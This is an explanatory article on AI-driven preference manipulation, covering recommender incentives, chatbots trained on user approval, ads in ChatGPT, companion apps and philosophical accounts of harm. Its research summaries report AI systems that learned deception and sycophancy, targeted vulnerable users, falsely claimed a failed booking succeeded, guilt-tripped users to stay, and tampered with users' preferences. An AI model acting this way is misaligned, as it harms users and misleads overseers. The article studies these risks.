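# AI-driven preference manipulation: whether it is a major societal risk and how to govern it

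## What is AI-driven preference manipulation?

AI-driven preference manipulation occurs when an AI system changes what a person wants by means that bypass or weaken the person's own judgement. A preference here is what someone wants or values, as distinct from what they believe to be true. It may be small, such as a taste for a certain kind of video, or large, such as the weight a person gives to friendship, money or a political cause. Preference change is a much broader notion that covers any lasting change in what a person wants, whatever its cause and whether good or bad. For example, people often acquire a taste for olives or lose interest in football without being manipulated.

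The subject draws on computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. It has grown because software now selects much of what people read and watch, and many people ask chatbots for advice or talk to them for company. Most of the research concerns influence that nobody planned, where a system trained for an ordinary commercial goal might change its users' preferences.

### The systems in question

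A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees, such as the next video, the posts in a feed or the products on a shop's front page. It usually does this by predicting how the user will respond. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, count recommenders among the most widely deployed algorithmic systems, shaping what billions of people see and buy every day. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, write that platforms infer what people like from their past behaviour and from the habits of similar users. Platforms have largely stopped relying on users' own ratings, which predict behaviour less well. The usual target is engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time or return visits.

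Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. This lets them answer almost anything a user types. A chatbot writes its own text for one reader and adjusts it with each turn of the conversation, whereas a recommender picks among items that other people made.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. In a video app, the action might be the clip it shows and the reward the minutes watched. Human-feedback training applies the same method to chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. But a confident tone may win approval for a wrong answer, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in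 *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) attributes chatbots' sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, partly to this kind of training.

### Beliefs and wants

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a runner a false belief by telling him that a new shoe halves the risk of knee injury. Suppose instead that the runner was content with his old pair, but craves the new shoe after watching videos about it for a month. His desire has changed, but he believes nothing false. He knows what the new shoe costs and that his old pair works just as well.

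A fact-check can address the injury claim, because the claim describes the world and evidence can show that it is wrong, but the craving contains no factual claim to check. Franklin and colleagues distinguish cognitive states, which represent what the world is like, from conative states, which include preferences and concern what the world ought to be like. A conative state can be unwise, or unwelcome to the person who has it, but it cannot be inaccurate.

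The line between beliefs and wants is less clear in practice, because many wants depend on beliefs. If the runner wanted the shoe only to protect his knees, the correction would probably end the want along with the belief. But correcting a belief doesn't remove a want that exposure, habit or emotion produced directly, which is one reason to treat preference manipulation as a separate problem from misinformation. The distinction also calls for care in interpreting the evidence, because most experiments on AI influence have measured beliefs, attitudes or stated intentions, and a person's opinion about a policy or a product may change while their underlying wants stay the same.

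Wants are also harder to observe. Researchers either ask people what they want (stated preferences) or infer it from their choices (revealed preferences), and Franklin and colleagues criticise both methods. People misreport their wants, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. People also act on impulse and by mistake, so their choices don't always reflect what they want. Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot show whether someone clicked on a thing because they wanted it or because their self-control slipped.

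### Manipulation and its neighbours

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour by communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) includes both rational persuasion and manipulation under the term, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It excludes coercion because a person can in theory resist persuasion, but not coercion. The shoe shop's chatbot could use any of these.

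| Form of influence | How it works | What the shop's chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Open (rational) persuasion | Offers relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person can weigh and reject | Compares the shoe with two rivals on price and test results |
| Nudge | Rearranges the setting of a choice without removing options or changing their cost | Lists the shoe first |
| Coercion | Leaves the person only one acceptable option | Threatens to block a refund he is owed unless he buys |
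| Deception | Induces a false belief | Invents the finding about knee injuries |
| Manipulation without deception | Exploits a bias, an emotion or a weak moment | Picks up that he feels ashamed of his body, and plays on it |

Manipulation acts on a person's reasoning, unlike coercion, in which the victim sees the situation clearly and takes the only tolerable option. Manipulation does not require lies. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend from flying and talks truthfully about recent plane crashes.

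The line between manipulation and nudging is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent fatality rate because the first wording makes consent more likely. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to choose one. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the wording for its effect is manipulative.

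Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. They concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Under their working definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Preference manipulation is manipulation that changes what a person wants.

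### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. Process harm occurs when the influence bypasses or overrides a person's judgement, which damages their autonomy whatever the outcome. Outcome harm occurs when the influence leaves the person ill, poorer or otherwise worse off.

A manipulative process and a harmful outcome can each occur without the other. An AI system might give someone accurate reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. The outcome would be harmful even though the process was blameless. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that later widens her choices in life. Most philosophers would still find the teacher's method regrettable, even if they forgave it.

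El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes are also harder to assess when an influence has changed what someone wants, because people usually judge whether someone is better off at least partly by whether they got what they wanted. A user whose tastes have narrowed to what the feed supplies may report complete satisfaction. Focusing on process avoids that problem, but it requires some way of telling when an influence has bypassed judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured process and outcome harms separately, although its outcome measures covered beliefs and behaviour, not preferences.

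### Four features of manipulation by software

Accounts of manipulation between people assume that the manipulator has a mind. To adapt these accounts to software, Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of AI manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They present these as dimensions of the concept rather than a complete definition, because each one has problems.

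A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues formalise this with a causal diagram. At each step *t*, a recommender takes an action *aₜ* (the post it shows) while the user is in a state *sₜ* (tastes, mood, beliefs), and it receives a reward *rₜ*. The action also affects the user's next state, *sₜ₊₁*, on which the next reward depends. If training maximises the sum *r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …*, there is a causal path from each action to later rewards through the user's state, and the system gains by moving the user into states where rewards are easier to obtain. An incentive alone does not prove that a system manipulates people, because the system may never learn the strategy if it lacks data or training. A system with no such incentive could also manipulate someone by accident.

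Intent distinguishes manipulation from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how an action will affect some objective. They add that this does not imply that the system is conscious or relieve its designers of responsibility.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition for manipulation, because someone who sees the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems too narrow, since nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are visible and the Stanford Encyclopedia treats them as clear cases of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns against tying manipulation to it too closely. Covertness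 is still a common basis for definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's "beliefs, emotions, or decisions", with no mention of wants, towards an objective hidden from the user.

Harm is the feature of manipulation that regulators care about most and the one that depends most on values. Comparing people with their former selves is not enough to identify harm, because people change anyway, often for the better. They could be compared with how they would have developed without the system, but someone would have to decide whether that means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. Counting every deliberate influence as manipulation would be too broad. A tutoring program that orders maths exercises has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and it has to do so to be useful.

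### Why intent is hard to apply

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a program that tests different versions of a platform's content, layout and notifications on its users, and keeps whichever versions increase a target such as time on the platform. Suppose it keeps a late-night message hinting that the user's friends are talking without him. A marketing manager who chose that message for its effect would be manipulating people. But here the engineers only set the program to increase use, and didn't know it had selected this message. The program selected it by comparing return rates, without any concept of loneliness.

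Carroll and colleagues review a formal test of intent from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. An action counts as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them, given the agent's own model of the world and goals. The program easily meets the first two conditions. The third is hard to apply because the program's model of the world is a table of return rates. One could say that the program intends more visits, but it is much harder to say that it intends to make anyone anxious or to make anyone want the app more, since nothing in it represents those things. Large language models may well represent them, but nobody can yet reliably determine what their world models contain.

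Philosophers disagree about whether a system in cases like this can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that it can. On this view, a system manipulates people if it shows them content partly because that content gets them to watch more than they would rationally have chosen, whatever its engineer intended. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that manipulation requires a manipulative intention or attitude, and concludes that much algorithmic curation is not manipulation and needs a different moral account. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists intermediate positions, including the view that a system manipulates when its designers took too little care to prevent it.

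The reading of manipulation that doesn't require intent is more practical for governance. An investigator can find out what a system selected for and how that affected users, but a search for intent may find only data on how often users returned. This reading also fits a definition based on whether an influence bypassed or weakened someone's judgement, since that is a fact about the person influenced.

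### From feeds to chatbots

Worry about preference manipulation is older than AI. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and critics have argued ever since that advertisers have far less power over desire than he thought.

The best-known version of the AI argument comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued that social media algorithms aim to maximise clicks, and that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" rather than to show people what they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and raises an objection that still has force. Its author accepts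 the logic but doubts that the algorithms of the day changed users' preferences, because doing so would gain far fewer clicks than showing users what they already liked. The author also notes that introducing someone to a new channel changes what they know about, which is different from changing what they want.

In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) started from Russell's passage and added that a recommender learns from behaviour its own earlier recommendations have already influenced. After enough rounds, nobody can tell whether it predicts well because it understands its users or because it has made them more predictable. The same problem applies to Russell's own proposal for safe AI, a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it learns from human behaviour. That behaviour is a poor guide if the machine's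 own actions alter it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that training a recommender for long-run results creates a direct incentive to shift users' preferences, and that designers should estimate those shifts before release.

The same concern applies to chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment did not test whether such tactics lastingly change what real people want.

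*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) extends the worry to models that learn each user's values over months. Such a model might gradually shift what a person wants in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing only to serve them. The paper calls this possibility "preference laundering" and supports it with argument rather than measurement. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports persistent shifts in participants' moral ratings after short conversations, and participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. Moral ratings reflect what people value more closely than policy opinions do, but a person can change their mind about what is wrong without wanting anything different.

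## Why would an AI system change what people want?

An AI system can change what people want as a side effect of its training, if people with altered tastes produce more of whatever the training rewards. Advertisers, app makers and political campaigns can also use AI to change people's wants deliberately, because they benefit from the change. And millions of people may come to like the same few suggestions simply because they see them every day, even if nobody planned it and no reward depends on it. A single chatbot might combine all three causes by carrying advertisements, training on its users' approval and describing the same sort of wedding to everyone who asks.

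### How a changed taste can pay

A hypothetical video app shows a user one item per round. At first, she clicks on 40 per cent of the documentaries it shows her and 10 per cent of the outrage clips. Each outrage clip she sees has a 10 per cent chance of permanently changing her taste, after which she clicks on 60 per cent of them. Documentaries don't change her taste.

If the app shows only documentaries, it earns 0.4*N* clicks on average over *N* rounds. If it shows only clips, her old taste has a 0.9ᵏ chance of surviving *k* of them. The expected number of clicks in each round therefore starts at 0.1 and rises towards 0.6, passing 0.4 in the tenth round. The expected total over *N* rounds is 0.6*N* − 5(1 − 0.9ᴺ).

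| Rounds | Clicks from documentaries only | Clicks from clips only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 22 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| 23 | 9.20 | 9.24 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 55.0 |

Showing clips gives a higher total reward than showing documentaries from round 23 on. A system rewarded over ten rounds should therefore show documentaries, and one rewarded over fifty should show clips, because the changed taste then has time to make up for the lower reward early on.

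Showing the user one clip while she still prefers documentaries loses the app 0.3 of a click now but gives it a 10 per cent chance of an extra 0.2 clicks in every later round, an average gain of 0.02 clicks a round. If the app can tell when her taste has changed, the clip is worth showing whenever more than 15 rounds remain. Instead of a fixed number of rounds, reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each round of delay. In this example, the clip is worth showing when γ exceeds 0.9375.

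The result depends heavily on how easily tastes change. If each clip had a 1 per cent chance of changing the user instead of 10 per cent, the app would need more than 150 remaining rounds. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the change is bad, since a music app that plays difficult jazz until the listener learns to love it could have the same numbers.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem in a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system counts every item at the score Bob gives it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders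 trained by reinforcement learning on engagement count this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, not what he wanted before the system changed him.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would find this strategy, which they called user tampering. By their definition, which does not refer to intent, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

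Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender offered 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began by clicking 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. They also built in a rule, loosely based on research into social media, that an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click their own side's articles afterwards.

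With left-wing users, the system spent about the first quarter of the session identifying their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, and the users, who had become more partisan, clicked these more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, it showed articles that matched the user's existing taste, because under the rule it had nothing to gain from doing otherwise.

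The simulation showed that a standard algorithm can discover such a plan, but it provides little evidence of how strongly real articles affect real readers, because Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and what they simulated was a change in the probability of a click, so their result doesn't distinguish a change in what readers want from a change in what they believe.

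A crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. A company could therefore have given up tampering with almost no loss of reward in this setting. Yet training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy, which suggests that a company can't rely on training to avoid tampering even when avoiding it would sacrifice little reward.

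### Do recommenders care only about the next click?

A common objection is that real recommenders don't plan 30 steps ahead. Many show whichever item they predict will get the best response. In the video app, a system like that would show documentaries forever.

The objection is partly out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans noted that platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendation. The stronger reply is that even when systems really are short-sighted, a process wrapped around them can reward long-run effects that they ignore, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

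Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives, as when its recommendations make its audience more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A system that learns only from the next click doesn't connect today's recommendation with the user's taste next month, so the incentive to change that taste is hidden from it.

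To test whether the incentive would stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary learners of this kind almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, cooperation became common. Each learner still counted only the current round, but those that had happened to cooperate earlier now scored higher, so the selection step copied them.

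Short-sightedness sometimes failed even without any selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that completely ignored the future still settled on cooperation. It tended to repeat its previous move, so it mostly cooperated right after having cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simulated news service. By design, each article raised a user's interest in similar articles, and users came back more or less often depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. The mix of users also changed, because some types of user came to use the service more and others less. This matters when interpreting real data, because a platform's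 audience can become more extreme even if no individual's tastes change.

Companies run a similar selection process by hand. Engineers retrain a recommender on fresh data, give competing versions to random groups of users for a few weeks, and keep the version that does best on a chosen measure. If that measure is retention, the share of users still active some time later, the winner may be a version that changes people's tastes in ways that bring them back. This can happen even if each version predicts only the next click. In the video app, the documentary version would win a test that lasted ten rounds, but the clips version would win if the test ran for fifty.

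Short-sighted systems can therefore be a problem, but this doesn't show that any platform has selected for changed tastes. For that to happen, a taste shift's effect on retention has to be large enough to stand out from everything else that affects it, and other improvements may be much easier to find. Settling how much this happens requires field experiments on feeds.

### Chatbots that train on users' approval

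Besides paid ratings, chatbot developers can train on their own users' reactions, which are free and arrive in huge numbers. Williams and Carroll simulated this practice with a small Llama model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

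| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Silence about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
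| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. In the therapy setting, the model learned to single out a vulnerable minority using cues in the users' backgrounds, even without a label marking who was gullible. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and Carroll used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them.

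The smoking example comes closest to changing a want, since the simulated user starts out undecided and ends up more likely to smoke. But the experiment measured what simulated users did, and Williams and Carroll admit that this setting was unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten steps also produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. So their results don't confirm the long-run investment in the video app. They suggest a simpler danger, that people may approve of harmful answers straight away.

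A milder case occurred in a real product a few months later, in spring 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained that the update had weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy, and that user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers. Tests before the release had given little warning, since most offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

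Meta has described a deliberate version of the same training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, then trained the chatbot partly to produce such answers. They chose hearts over other signals in part because hearts correlated with retention. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of chatbot answers that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that the hearts made anyone stay.

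In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained chatbot received 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline, a rise from about 0.10 to 0.13 per cent of answers. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. A less strongly trained version gained about 10 per cent more hearts and lost 4 per cent in helpfulness.

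The training also taught the chatbot to end conversations, because users often leave a heart when they finish one. This is the opposite of the endless engagement that people usually fear. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The case suggests that a system will optimise for the measure its developers chose even when that works against the company's wider aim. But Han and colleagues measured reactions to answers and did not examine whether anyone's wants had changed.

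Han and colleagues suggest trying retention as a signal in future, but warn that long-term signals are harder to model. Better simulations of users could make this modelling easier. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts whether a person will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next item, given up to 150 of their earlier interactions. The data came from logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. A developer can use such a simulator to test thousands of strategies without waiting for real people to respond. If the simulator has captured how earlier items affect later reactions, a system trained against it could also learn to exploit those effects.

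### Advertising inside assistants

Advertisers want to influence what people buy, so they may deliberately use AI systems to change what people want. They can now reach people inside a conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had earlier said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy.

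ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion within 200 days of launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October it had expanded to 89 countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly users. Not all of those users see advertisements, which appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

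OpenAI's rules, as The Decoder described them before the launch, require advertisements to be labelled and separate from the chatbot's answers. They bar advertisements for users who are, or appear to be, under 18, and keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. The company says advertisers have no influence on what the chatbot writes. If that is true, it prevents the most worrying case, in which a person asks for neutral advice and receives a sales pitch.

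But the conversation still determines which advertisement a person sees. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, after which advertisers bid for the space. Someone who would type only "running shoes" into a search engine may also tell a chatbot that they have just been through a divorce and want to feel attractive again. Whether advertisers can use such details depends on OpenAI's rules and how well those rules work.

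Much of this advertising probably changes no one's wants. A person who asks for Mexican recipes and sees an offer for tortillas learns about a product that serves an existing want. Advertising comes closer to changing preferences when it creates the demand it satisfies, and new measurement methods could push it in that direction. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports pilots of geographical incrementality tests, which compare sales in areas with and without a campaign to find out how many purchases it caused. When advertisers pay for extra sales instead of every sale, they gain by reaching people who would not otherwise have bought, rather than people who were about to buy anyway. Some of the new buyers will only have lacked information, and a sales test can't distinguish them from people who acquired a new desire.

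Conversational advertisements raise a further problem because, even if they are clearly labeled, the seller can respond to each doubt as it comes up. The Decoder describes planned formats in which users can question an advertiser's chatbot before they buy.

### What a platform knows and the user doesn't

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, models how a platform can profit from knowing more than its customers. The platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user learns the quality of each product slowly, by trying it. Some products are "glossy", meaning that their attractive features hide their faults for a while. The platform can identify these products using data from many earlier customers, but a single user can't.

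The outcome depends on how long a product's superficial appeal, or gloss, lasts. If it wears off quickly, a poor product soon disappoints, so the platform earns more by using its data to guide people towards good ones, which also benefits users. If the gloss lasts, the platform earns more by steering users towards glossy, low-quality products, which leaves them worse off. A wider choice of products can make matters worse because it gives the platform more glossy ones to offer.

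The users in this model always want quality but hold false beliefs about where to find it, so the model describes manipulation through beliefs. In the video app example, the user's taste changes without her believing anything false. The condition about time probably applies to changes in taste too. A platform has less reason to create a craving that people regret within a day than one they regret after five years.

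### Companions, shopping agents and campaigns

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and they earn more when people keep using them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular apps reply when a user says goodbye (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). About two-fifths of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret still to come, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm. In experiments with American adults, such replies kept people in the conversation longer. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

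Unlike Meta's chatbot, which hurried users out, the companion product pressed them to stay. One wellness app in the sample used none of these tactics, so they aren't a necessary part of the product. The experiments measured how long people stayed and how many messages they sent after saying goodbye, along with reactions such as a wish to quit the app. A person who stays ten more minutes out of annoyance doesn't want the companion more, and may want it less. Showing lasting attachment would require evidence from weeks of use. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats chatbot output that steers people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction" as one of several families of manipulative design.

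A shopping agent is an AI system that searches, compares and sometimes buys on a person's behalf. Geo News reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September 2026. An agent has more opportunity to change what a buyer wants while the buyer is still deciding what matters than when it makes the purchase. Quietly buying the wrong shoes fails to serve a want but doesn't change it. But if an agent keeps sorting running shoes by appearance and praising their colour, a buyer who once cared only about comfort may come to care about colour too. A seller who pays for the agent has a reason to encourage this, though no experiment described here has tested whether it works.

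Sellers and campaigns could also train their own models, and competition would give them a reason to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of a message, and the model learned from the version they preferred. In the election task, one trained Llama model won about 55 per cent of simulated votes against its untrained version. Both models had instructions to stay truthful, but the share of the Llama model's messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23 to 25 per cent.

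As a side effect, disinformation in social media posts almost tripled for one model, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, but fell for the other. Harmful content rose in about nine comparisons out of ten, usually from a low base. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. In 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, people said the trained model's version was more likely to make them buy. These answers are stated intentions about a single purchase. The study supports the claim that competition for approval can make messages less honest, but it does not show whether the messages change what voters or buyers want.

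OpenAI's rule against advertisements on political topics limits one way political sponsors can reach users, but it doesn't apply to a campaign that runs its own chatbot. Political persuasion also tends to target beliefs, such as beliefs about what a candidate has done. A campaign changes what people want when it gets them to care more about border control than about schools, which it may do without making any false statements.

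### Exposure without an incentive

Tastes can also narrow when an AI system isn't rewarded for changing them. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about them. Advertisers have relied on this effect ever since, but it also occurs when no one is trying to persuade.

A language model's defaults are the answers it gives when a user doesn't specify what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* traces many of these defaults to developers averaging people's ratings. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, training on the average produces a model that is direct with everyone. There may be a few thousand raters and more than a billion users. The paper cites research in which models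 asked to describe a wedding defaulted to Western customs.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 users initially prefer careful answers, but everyone gets direct ones. Each year, 5 per cent of those who still prefer careful answers get used to direct ones and come to prefer them. After ten years, only about 24 of the original 40 still prefer careful answers. The developer gains nothing from this change, and training did not reward the system for causing it.

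Scale makes AI influence different from ordinary influence. Teachers, friends and shop assistants influence people in different ways, so their effects on a population partly cancel out. A single model influences all its users in the same way, so a small push that would hardly matter from one adviser can shift a whole population in the same direction. Comparing users with each other won't reveal the shift, because they have all moved.

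There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large. People can ask for something else, they use several models, and they spend most of their lives with other people. A chatbot can also widen tastes by suggesting a composer or a cuisine that the user would never have come across. The argument that chatbots narrow tastes rests on known psychology and on evidence about what models produce. Finding out whether this narrowing happens would require trials that track what people want over time.

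*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* recommends fitting the model to each person as a remedy. A model that remembers who likes careful answers no longer pushes everyone towards direct ones. But Williams and Carroll point out that such tailoring can also exploit vulnerable users, and that this can look just like good personal service from the outside.

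## When does a change in someone's wants count as a harm?

Other people shape almost everything a person wants. Parents teach children to like vegetables and to care about telling the truth, schools try to create a taste for reading, and friends pass on their ambitions and their support for a football team. If shaping someone's wants were harmful in itself, every upbringing would be harmful. An account of harmful AI influence therefore has to distinguish harmful changes from other changes, a problem economists and philosophers were working on long before AI.

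### Wants that other people create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through the example of neighbours who already own the product. He called this the dependence effect, and used it to attack the usual defence of ever-rising production, which is that it satisfies people's wants. If production creates those wants, satisfying them is weak evidence that anyone is better off.

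The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion doesn't follow. People are born wanting little more than food, shelter and sex, and they learn their other wants from the people around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek added that many producers compete to influence tastes, so no single producer determines what a consumer wants.

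The point about novels refutes any standard that condemns a want merely because someone else produced it. The point about competition is weaker against some AI systems. A cereal advertisement appears alongside competing ads, whereas a feed's algorithm selects everything on the page and records how each reader responds. Some competition remains, because people can still close the app or use another one.

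In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference because the fox stops wanting what he can't have, without noticing or choosing the change. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if the branch dropped. Someone who deliberately trains himself to want less does not have an adaptive preference in this sense. Neither does someone who has tried both town and country and come to prefer the town, since she has learned something and will probably still prefer it after moving away. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists adaptive preferences among the reasons why satisfying people's preferences may not make them better off. A user whose feed has stopped offering documentaries could lose interest in them in the same way as the fox.

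The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have wants about their own wants. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wishes it would stop moving him to act, while the other is glad to have it. Only the unwilling addict acts on a desire he rejects. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning while wishing she didn't want to is in the same position.

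### Four standards and where each fails

These arguments suggest four ways to judge a change in someone's wants: by their earlier preferences, by their later ones, by whether, on informed reflection, they approve of having the want (reflective endorsement), or by the fairness of the process that produced the change.

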